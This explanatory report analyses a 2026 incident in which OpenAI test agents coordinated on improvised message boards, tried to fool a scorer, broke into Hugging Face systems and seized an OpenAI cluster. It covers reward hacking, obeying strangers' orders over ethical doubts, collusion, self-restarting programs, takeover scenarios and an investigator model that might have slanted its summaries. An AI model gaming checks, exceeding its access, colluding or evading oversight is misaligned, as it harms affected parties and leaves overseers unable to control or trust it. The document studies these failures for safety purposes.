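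Several agents did this anyway. One reasoned that it might still pass its task and would have no further use for the board: "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." PHASEONE[big] later had agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One recruit, URI23816B, eventually sent back part of the command that started the scorer. A dozen or more agents had offered it help.

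Other experiments could end a run immediately. An agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try something that might restart its working environment or crash it permanently. 53927 agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, a coordinator approved an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". The volunteer believed it was poisoned and went ahead.

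Not every agent was so willing. Agent 49903, which had first proposed reporting on the scorer, planned an ambitious version of its own experiment and then weighed the risks. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it had would be accepted. The experiment could help only if the flag was rejected, which it thought less than 5% likely, and it saw perhaps a 20% chance that the experiment would ruin its result. It removed its program minutes before submitting.

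### How KAM1196A made up its mind

KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task. Its first reason was that the coordinator assumed it was willing to be sacrificed and, in its words, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours.

Another agent, ARVO36861B, pressed KAM1196A to go ahead. It argued that KAM1196A was poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the information would "save hundreds". ARVO36861B ended its message by asking KAM1196A to honour its commitment.

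KAM1196A then wrote what it called an "emotional check". It noted that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget. It weighed this against "continuity and fairness", by which it seems to have meant keeping its promise and doing its share. It also noted that the information would be valuable to many agents, and that its own prospects were already worse because it had seen the flag. It added up the expected benefits for everyone, decided in favour of sacrifice, and ended its reasoning with "We'll honor."

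The agent had several motives, including obedience to a coordinator, a promise, concern for other agents and the belief that it had little to lose. Its reluctance suggests that it still gave some weight to its own task. The words about emotions and gut feelings are weak evidence that it felt anything. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

The argument that persuaded KAM1196A was also wrong. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so KAM1196A could have passed by submitting the flag it had seen. If it went through with the experiment, it gave up a likely pass to learn about a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

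### A new aim, or a cheap gesture?

One interpretation is that helping other agents had become a goal in its own right. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and meant them to work alone. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task didn't tell agents to help each other, but still thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself. Others worked on problems that had nothing to do with their own tasks. The investigators saw very few explicit trades and didn't notice agents benefiting from the board while leaving the work to others. Cotra calls this "peer altruism" and adds that agents pressed one another to accept sacrifices "in a very human way".

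On the other reading, the agents sacrificed little. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget, and these agents believed they had almost no chance of succeeding at their own tasks. EARLY[big] had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run, but it was poisoned too, and decided its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". Agent 49903, which expected to pass, wouldn't take the risk.

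Some invented numbers show how much an agent's decision could depend on what it would give up. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that by giving this up it can raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain three (300 × 0.01), so it would agree if it valued another agent's pass at least 1/150 as much as its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, that threshold would rise to one-sixth. An agent that didn't care whether the others passed would refuse in both cases.

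That agents gave up little by helping can therefore explain why a slight concern for other agents was enough, but they still needed some reason to help, and it could have been something other than concern. An agent might have taken a coordinator's message as an instruction and complied without caring about anyone, as KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective suggests. It might also have seen the whole test as a joint effort, as the wiki agents perhaps did. A commenter on Cotra's post proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. That explains most of what happened between 8 and 13 July, but it fits badly with agents that expected to fail their own tasks so that others could pass.

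The evidence best supports a real but fairly weak tendency to help other agents, which affected behaviour most when the agents seemed to have little to lose by helping. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the table showed this tendency as a reason for joining the attack, so it explains the experiments better than the break-in. Whether it counts as an unassigned goal depends partly on OpenAI's training, which deliberately taught the model to collaborate in some settings. The agents' sacrifices also show no sign of a drive for self-preservation.

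An experiment could separate these explanations. OpenAI could tell poisoned agents the truth about the scorer and see whether they still volunteer. It could also ask agents with solvable tasks to take the same risks, and vary whether the request comes from a coordinator or an equal. If agents volunteered only when they thought they had already failed, or only when a coordinator told them to, calling their behaviour altruism would be misleading.

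### How far the investigation can be trusted

The investigators couldn't run such experiments on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They had to rely on what the agents had written at the time.

OpenAI gave the researchers the board's contents (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and identified a likely source for six more. The check mattered because the smaller set of transcripts OpenAI first supplied had covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

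The investigation's terms were narrow. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for investigations of such cases to establish both the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. This investigation did not cover how training and deployment had produced the motives, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

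OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing else important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerns how the main model was trained and used, which bears directly on where its aims came from. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's own report also leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI included essentially none of the models' reasoning.

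Critics said an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI controlled the questions, the evidence and whether the investigators would be invited back. The investigators accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from letting researchers in had influenced their drafting and redactions. However, OpenAI invited them back twice when they asked for more data, and Platformer noted that the company did not have to disclose this much. The terms seem to have restricted what the investigators could ask more than what they found, much of which embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted its account of why the agents attacked.

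A more serious problem for judging the agents' motives is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading of the transcripts. The three investigators delegated this to it because they had six days on site and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule it out. They worried that it might have made the agents look better motivated, or better coordinated, than they were. It also picked out many of the examples of agents helping one another, so someone should check those by hand before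 relying on them as evidence of altruism.

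## Why did these agents act as they did, and is it goal misgeneralisation?

Goal misgeneralisation probably explains why OpenAI's agents teamed up with strangers. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and they seem to have kept doing so with agents that had unrelated tasks. Goal misgeneralisation explains their cheating less well, because training had sometimes rewarded cheating directly. Most of the evidence for this account comes from OpenAI, and nobody appears to have run the experiment that would test it.

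### A coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one throughout training, then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, one of them in a video game called CoinRun. The agent has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" worked equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

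The agent had been rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the reward wasn't at fault. But training didn't show whether the coin or the end of the level mattered, and the end seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute goal like this when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. They compare such systems to humans, who were shaped by evolution to leave descendants but tend to care more about things like food and love.

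Someone watching the agent faces the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues infer its goal with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

A goal becomes more probable when the agent's behaviour fits that goal better than the alternatives. Suppose an observer thinks the coin and the end of the level are equally likely goals. Watching a training level changes nothing, because an agent with either goal would behave the same way there. Now suppose the coin has moved, and an agent seeking the coin would miss it 5% of the time, while an agent heading for the end would miss it 80% of the time. A single miss raises the probability that the agent's goal is the end of the level from 50% to 94% (0.80 ÷ 0.85).

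The researchers' formal definition also requires the agent's behaviour to look more like the pursuit of some reward than like a fixed routine. An agent that gets stuck against a wall has failed, but it hasn't misgeneralised a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must have been capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a small adjustment, such as a different prompt, would get it to do the task well. Like Dennett's account, the paper's definition is based only on behaviour and doesn't require the system to have an inner desire.

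Two of the other experiments resemble the events of 2026 more closely than CoinRun does. In one, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself.

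Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it had an expert partner to follow. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited them in the wrong order, and the agent kept following, even though it could see it was losing points.

More varied training can prevent such mistakes if it varies the right thing. CoinRun generated a huge variety of levels, but this didn't help while the coin was always at the end. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a later agent learned to seek the coin after practising on levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward information on those levels.

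### When the score is wrong

In reward hacking, the agent does what earns a high score, but the score rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. This behaviour earned a high score, so fixing the scoring would correct it. The same fix would not work for the CoinRun agent, because its scoring was already correct and gave its bad behaviour a low score.

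Both failures can happen together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. A developer may reward the wrong thing, and the system may then apply what it learned in other situations where it does even more harm.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded cheating by the models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that didn't let it set the time, so it took control of the machine and changed the record. OpenAI says the rewards agents received in such cases made similar behaviour more likely. In a later review of chains of thought, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

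OpenAI says the days of extra work the agents spent on cheating in July brought "no improvement on evaluation score", because the check they were trying to fool wasn't in use. Their goal of passing stayed the same, and they wasted the effort because of a false belief, so the resemblance to the CoinRun agent running past its coin is superficial. Their attempts to fool the scorer are best described as failed reward hacking by models that had learned in training that cheating could be rewarded.

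### How the message boards began

According to OpenAI, the boards grew out of training tasks with missing files. On 8 May 2026, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. While trying to get online, the agent happened to leave a file in an internal store of software that many agents used. On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared log-in, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this.

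OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. A model can start a few helper agents, give them parts of a task and exchange messages with them through an official tool. The company believes the improvised channels began as a generalisation from this training. In the rare cases it found, an agent often left a note as a reminder to itself or to test a system. Another agent then came across the note and sometimes inferred that it wasn't alone. Wijk and colleagues report a similar suggestion from one researcher, that agents may have followed requests on the board because they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

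Reinforcement learning can encourage agents to use a message board even if no one at the company knows it exists. Suppose agents look for notes from other agents in 1% of their attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. If each round of training strengthens each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the odds that an agent looks for notes triple every round. The share of attempts in which it does so rises from 1% to 3%, then 8%, 21%, 45% and 71%. If looking for notes didn't help, the share would stay at 1%. Real training is much less regular, but the same pressure exists.

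OpenAI's figures show a narrower change. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This would make sense if training mainly strengthened useful communication. However, the figures come only from OpenAI's review of its own model, and it had refined its search with hindsight.

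As on the German wiki, it is harder to explain why an agent would answer someone else's question. Perhaps training reinforced reading and posting together, because an agent that visits a board for help may post there too, and training can't easily separate the actions that led to success from the rest. Or agents may have learned to answer questions in team training, where helping another agent served the shared task.

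### Tasks with no honest solution

An impossible task makes the pressure to cheat much stronger. Because no honest attempt can succeed, any reward for success goes to agents that cheated, so training on the task can teach a model to look for workarounds. A scorer could instead give credit to an agent that recognises the problem and stops, and OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of such scorers.

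ExploitGym was a test, so the agents' results in July didn't feed back into the model in this way. But the model had already learned to cheat and improvise, and no honest approach could solve the test's impossible tasks.

No one knows exactly how many of the tasks were impossible. The tasks in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) come from real software flaws, some of which may do no more than crash a program, and the researchers don't have a known solution for every task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports their estimate of 30% to 40%, which seems to come from an emailed reply to its author.

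This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that only 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, but the two figures may measure different things. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, whereas Wang and colleagues also required the agent to use the specified weakness. In their trials, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer can therefore count a task as solved even if it is impossible as written.

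Models also differ in how long they keep trying. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the weakness unusable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed on each task, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes. Opus 4.7 also solved only 7 tasks, while Opus 4.6 solved 15, so developers have a reason to train for persistence. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on ExploitGym. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

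### What four explanations predict

Several explanations of the agents' behaviour on the boards have some support, and more than one may be true. They would lead us to expect different things.

| Explanation | What agents should do | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the score by any means | Use a board when stuck, and help others only if it pays | 93% of the tasks discussed in July were ones no OpenAI model had solved | Some agents risked their own results for others |
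| Team training that carried over | Help strangers and take orders from them, even for no gain | Coordinators gave out work and hundreds of agents did it | Some agents refused to join |
| Instrumental convergence | Seek access and resources whatever the task, and try to keep running | 66 of 100 agents wanted log-in details or shared infrastructure | Some agents agreed to end their own runs |
| Imitation of stories about AI | Behave like machines in fiction, on easy tasks as well as hard ones | Agents called themselves a "swarm" | Their aims were mostly mundane |

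Score-seeking explains why the agents were so interested in the scorer, and why those with solvable tasks mostly stayed away from the board. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. It suggests that a model could want to pass its current task, to do the kinds of things that had succeeded before, and to gain generally useful abilities. This broader explanation can account for much more than a desire to pass alone, including sacrifices for other agents, since cooperation may have been rewarded in training. But it is harder to test, because almost anything an agent does might resemble something that was once rewarded.

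Agents could also help others for selfish reasons. In one chain of thought that OpenAI quotes, an agent considered helping another and noted that "our task doesn't benefit". It then reasoned that the group might find a general solution if someone freed up its time. An agent that expected to share in that solution may have helped for its own benefit. This doesn't explain why agents would help if they expected their runs to end before they could benefit.

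Team training explains those cases better. In training, the agents a model could talk to were normally its teammates, working on the same task for the same operator, so "help my team" and "help any agent I can talk to" would have led to much the same behaviour. On the July board the two goals called for different behaviour, as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun when the coin was moved. The agent PHASEONE[big] gave out work much as a lead agent does to its helpers, and many agents carried it out. Team training also fits the German wiki, where agents posted answers that could help only the agents behind them.

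Orders from strangers could even overcome an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and carried on. Like the agent that followed a bad partner between the coloured spheres, it deferred to another agent when it had good evidence that this was a mistake. But other agents looked at the same board and left, including one that described what was happening there as "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part. This would be hard to explain if team training had simply taught the model to obey any agent, so whatever it taught must compete with other dispositions.

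Anderson considers the teamwork less worrying if it came from team training than if it is a general strategy that models discover because it earns high scores. A developer can change how it trains teams, but if models tend to discover collusion whenever it helps, new forms of collusion could keep appearing. The UK's AI Security Institute also saw Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate with other agents without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar team training, and says confirming this would help show how easily the behaviour arises.

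Instrumental convergence needs no special training. Langosco and colleagues cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 work for the idea that a system pursuing almost any misaligned goal may seek power or deceive its operators because doing so is useful. Passwords, computing power and internet access help with many tasks, so a capable agent could work out for itself that it should collect them. It would probably also lose interest once they stopped being useful, as PHASEONE[big] seems to have done when a search of Hugging Face's network found nothing relevant to its task.

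Others look more like the agent that kept collecting keys. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead sought access and information that might help the group. "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary," one noted. Training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, so they may have sought access partly out of habit. Omohundro's argument also gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve anything afterwards. Agents that volunteered to end their runs were putting something else first, although an agent that cared only about its task might also have accepted shutdown if it thought the task was lost.

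Imitation of fiction explains the July agents' vocabulary better than their actions. They spoke of sacrifice, a collective and "permadeath", a term from computer games. But they spent days working on a scorer and its files, which is unlike a typical science-fiction plot, and they turned to the board when they were stuck. Role-play explained much of what agents wrote on Moltbook, where they had few demands on them. Stories may influence later models more, because Anderson expects accounts of the attack to appear in their training data.

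### Does the definition fit?

The agents' willingness to work with strangers fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation quite well. They worked together competently, and the goal of helping whoever was on the board describes their behaviour better than the goal OpenAI presumably intended, which was to help authorised teammates.

They also seem to meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the system could have done what its developer intended. Agents with impossible tasks couldn't get the flag in the approved way, but they could have stayed within bounds and stopped. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. A small adjustment was therefore enough to greatly change the behaviour, at least in the model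 tested. That model may not have been the main one from the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

Goal misgeneralisation is a poorer description of what happened after the first notes in May. Shah and colleagues reserve the term for systems that received correct feedback in training. OpenAI says training reinforced the agents' use of improvised channels, so by July their feedback had been wrong for some time. Most likely, team training gave agents the idea of contacting one another, the idea carried over to agents they weren't meant to contact, and faulty rewards then strengthened it.

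Score-seeking best explains the cheating and the attack's focus on the scorer. Team training best explains why the agents obeyed coordinators and helped strangers, including most of the sacrifices. The agents searched for log-in details mostly as a means to other ends and partly out of habit, and some of their wording probably came from fiction. The team-training explanation is the least certain, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model that lacked that training.

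### Removing one cause at a time

Anthropic has made a comparison of this kind for a different problem. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents run competing businesses, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. This is much better evidence of a cause than a rate that rises during training, but it doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

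OpenAI could do the same for the message boards. It would train two versions of a model, one with team training and one without, and give each version both solvable and impossible tasks. Every agent would have somewhere to leave messages. Neither version should have had access to an improvised board in training, since that could have taught both the habit.

| | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks |
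|---|---|---|
| **With team training** | Agents cooperate if team training is enough by itself | Agents cooperate on either explanation |
| **Without team training** | Agents rarely cooperate on either explanation | Agents cooperate if score-seeking is enough by itself |

If agents cooperated only when they had both team training and impossible tasks, neither cause would be enough alone. If they cooperated in all four cases, something else would be responsible, such as the general helpfulness that developers train into models. The researchers would also need to count different kinds of cooperation separately. An agent that asks for an answer may only be trying to pass, whereas one that gives up its own chance of passing to help a stranger probably has a further goal.

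The same set-up could test the other explanations. To test instrumental convergence, the researchers could offer agents log-in details that were plainly irrelevant to their task. An agent that understood this and took them anyway would be acting out of habit or for possible later use. To test imitation, the researchers could reword the instructions and the messages on the board to remove anything that sounded like science fiction.

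Giving the original model only solvable tasks would be the cheapest test because it requires no training, but OpenAI would first have to restore access to the model. Training a new model without teamwork would cost far more, though a smaller model might be enough. Results from a small model could be misleading if it wasn't capable of organising a board.

OpenAI's fixes won't settle the question, because the company is changing several things at once. It is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and it has tightened its security and monitoring. If the boards disappear, it will be hard to say which change was responsible.

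Training models to distrust such instructions is much like moving the coin in some of CoinRun's levels, because it gives the model examples in which helping its team and obeying a stranger lead to different results. A few such examples made a big difference in CoinRun, but the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. OpenAI learned which goals its agents might have confused only after the agents had attacked another company, and it acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

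## Could such communities lead to a loss of human control?

An agent community could contribute to a loss of human control, but none has caused one so far. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI stopped the tests behind it within about a day of a security alert on 19 July. People disagree about how much harder the next group of agents would be to stop.

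The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, was published in February, five months before the July attack. It concluded that existing systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

The argument that a community could get there has five steps:

1. Agents come to share an unassigned goal.
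2. The goal outlasts their individual runs.
3. The group gains computing power and access to important systems.
4. It resists removal.
5. Later, more capable models join it.

The five steps in this argument make one another more likely, so treating them as independent can make the argument look weaker than it is. Agents that can obtain computing power without anyone noticing are probably also good at avoiding removal, and a group that survives longer will meet more new models. If each step independently had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 3%. If the first step had a 50% chance, and each later step an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 20%. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

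### A goal that agents share and pass on

In July, hundreds of agents shared the aim of fooling a scorer, but as a way to do well on the test OpenAI had given them. Their weaker tendency to help one another is a better candidate for a shared goal that nobody assigned. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the attack. There is still no known case of a large group of agents adopting a goal that no person had planted and that conflicted with their task, then pursuing it after the task ended.

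Disagreement among agents could prevent a loss of human control. OpenAI found that its agents often got in each other's way, and that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, 24 of the 100 agents objected to cheating. The researchers, quoted by Clark, called this promising but thought it was not enough without supporting institutions. Objectors can hold a group back only if they have some power over it or someone outside the group listens to them.

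A shared goal also has to survive the end of each run. In July, agents kept projects going by leaving notes for others, and some of their customs lasted too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents which rediscovered the message board after 13 July began signing their messages, as earlier agents had. Agents had also kept using boards after OpenAI wiped an earlier one. According to OpenAI, an improvised board was available while its model was being trained. The readiness to use a board was therefore probably part of the model, and not just picked up from old messages.

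The agents mostly passed on techniques, files and log-in details that were useful for the same kind of test. A later agent with a solvable task would have had little reason to continue their work. To show that a goal had outlasted the runs that produced it, someone would have to find agents still pursuing it when it no longer helped with any test. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model away, which was sensible but meant that nobody could look for such agents.

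### Computing power and access

The July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and on 19 July other agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, a group of linked computers.

It is less clear that they could have used this access to run more agents. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said the agents probably didn't have the necessary permissions during the period the investigators studied, which ended on 13 July. Each agent had a task and a limited budget, and agents thought constantly about how much they had left. Cotra expects that if one of them had found an easy way to launch more agents, it would have posted the method on the board and others would have used it. The agents that controlled the cluster on 19 July may have been able to launch more.

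Cotra uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents that run unmonitored and without a human having launched them. Such agents would have no test to submit and no budget set by a person, so they could work on the group's projects full time. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them using a small share of an AI company's computers. A larger group would get more done but would be more likely to attract attention.

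### Resisting removal

Some of what the agents left behind was hard to remove. Patel quoted Hugging Face's technical report, which describes programs that restarted themselves across 11 machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.

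There is much less evidence that the agents tried to stop anyone from switching them off. Some volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs. The agents that took over the cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous, Cotra noted, that their activity alerted OpenAI's security staff, who quickly shut them down.

The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Their programs at Hugging Face could restart themselves, but the models directing the attack ran at OpenAI, and the attack faded after most of those runs ended. A group of agents would be far harder to remove if it had copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers elsewhere. Cotra thinks future agents might do this, and might also get other companies' freely available models to help them.

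People can also fail to use the control they have. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board during a test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. By 23 July, the company's records showed that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use. The agents didn't have to resist in either case. A hidden group could survive for a while because nobody realised that it mattered or remembered to check every machine.

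### Later models joining

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's upcoming model, but its later training, which does much to shape a model's behaviour, was different.

The later agents were also taking a test, so they may have used another agent's tools for their own purposes without adopting its goal. Cotra's scenario requires a hidden group to contact each new model and instruct it to join, or to tamper with its training data to make it loyal. No one has seen either happen. The plan could also fail badly, because a new model that didn't share the group's goal might refuse to join or tell someone.

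### What a community adds to the threat from one agent

Many fears about loss of control were originally about a single very capable system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) is about groups of agents instead. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals fail to work together, from conflict and from collusion, where agents cooperate against people's wishes. The July board mainly involved collusion, but also a good deal of miscoordination.

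A community can work on a project for longer than a single agent can. If a project takes 30 days and each agent's run lasts three days, ten agents working in turn can finish it by leaving each other good notes. Wijk and colleagues believe the July group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

Google DeepMind researchers take this idea further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI as capable as humans across most kinds of work might first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, rather than as a single system. If so, tests of individual agents could miss what the network can do. The July group supports the general point about testing, but nearly all its agents were copies of one model, whereas the researchers describe a mix of agents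 with different skills.

A community can also cause harm that no single agent planned. Several of the July agents each contributed a piece of the attack on Hugging Face, and none appears to have planned the whole attack at the outset. This makes such harm harder to spot in advance by inspecting a single agent, although many of the July agents did recognise that they were acting outside their task.

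Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Suppose 100 agents learn of a dangerous plan, and each has a 5% chance of warning a person. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If they all respond in the same way, it is 5%. Patel once thought that an AI conspiracy would collapse because some member would report it, but said the July attack had changed his mind. None of the agents in the investigators' transcripts alerted a human.

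Real copies fall between these extremes. The objectors in DeepMind's experiment ran on the same model as the cheats, and some July agents left the board because they thought the attack was unethical. But they left quietly and didn't warn anyone about it.

### Cotra's case that July was over halfway

Cotra wrote in August that the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a typical agent worked alone, might edit the tests its code had to pass, and might finish in minutes. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked for days on projects that outlasted individual runs, made sacrifices for one another and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Cotra thinks another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try very hard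 to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company.

Cotra thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. In an explanation added on 30 August, Cotra made clear that this was not a forecast of a takeover in that time, as some readers had thought. The rest of the scenario has no date. The hidden group would weaken the systems meant to detect it and bring in newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. The group could end up controlling the company's operations and the development of its future models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models, the group might then be able to seize power by force.

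The 50% figure is not a probability, and no scale exists for checking it. The rest of the way may also be much harder than the part already covered. The July agents got as far as they did while few people were watching them closely, whereas a takeover would have to succeed against people trying to stop it. Cotra's more specific claim about hidden deployments is easier to test, although nobody would know it had come true if a group hid successfully.

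Cotra also doubts that people would recognise the signs. If a hidden group interfered with an AI investigator, such as the error-prone model that read most of the July transcripts, people might mistake the investigator's omissions for ordinary carelessness.

### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a broader and more urgent warning. He had led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

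Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that someone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. This is much more extreme than a loss of control. If a group of agents escaped to computers where nobody could find them, people would have lost control of that group, but it would not be running the world.

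Two other estimates from Christiano describe different events, so they don't conflict. One, from the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is about a 10% chance of an actual takeover next year. The other, reported by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Such an AI might not try to take over, or might try and fail. If both estimates cover the same year, and a takeover would require such an AI, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once that AI exists (0.10 ÷ 0.33).

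*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of the July attack. In the scenario, a hidden group of AIs gains control of the company that made it and copies itself elsewhere. Billions of copies, each more capable than a human, then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Häggström reports that Christiano considers this plausible within six to twelve months but stresses how uncertain the timing is.

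The risk of losing control depends largely on whether AI systems soon begin to improve AI research so quickly that each generation builds a far better one. The July agents showed that copies of a model can organise themselves, but this is little evidence of how fast AI could improve itself. Patel, who interviewed both researchers, told Cotra that such rapid improvement might not begin in earnest until the 2030s. Cotra replied that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice a hidden group but would not guarantee that they did.

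### The case that July was less alarming

The July agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and they would have had no reason to continue once they had passed or the test had been cancelled. On this view, that goal gave them very little reason to overthrow a government. They were cheating on an unusually large scale, and people shouldn't read ambitions for power into their behaviour.

Cotra argues that agents can pursue a narrow aim by very broad means. Agents given impossible tests would have good reason to set up a hidden group to help them cheat. That group could continue after the original agents had gone, and the groups best at sustaining themselves would last longest. This is probably the most speculative part of the argument. The July agents did look for access and resources that might be useful later, but nobody has seen a group of agents outlast its original purpose.

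The agents also rarely tried to deceive people, and they would have to do so far more to keep an organisation secret from their developer for months. Cotra says they "barely even thought about humans". They planned their cheating openly in their chains of thought, and the known attempts to mislead people were minor.

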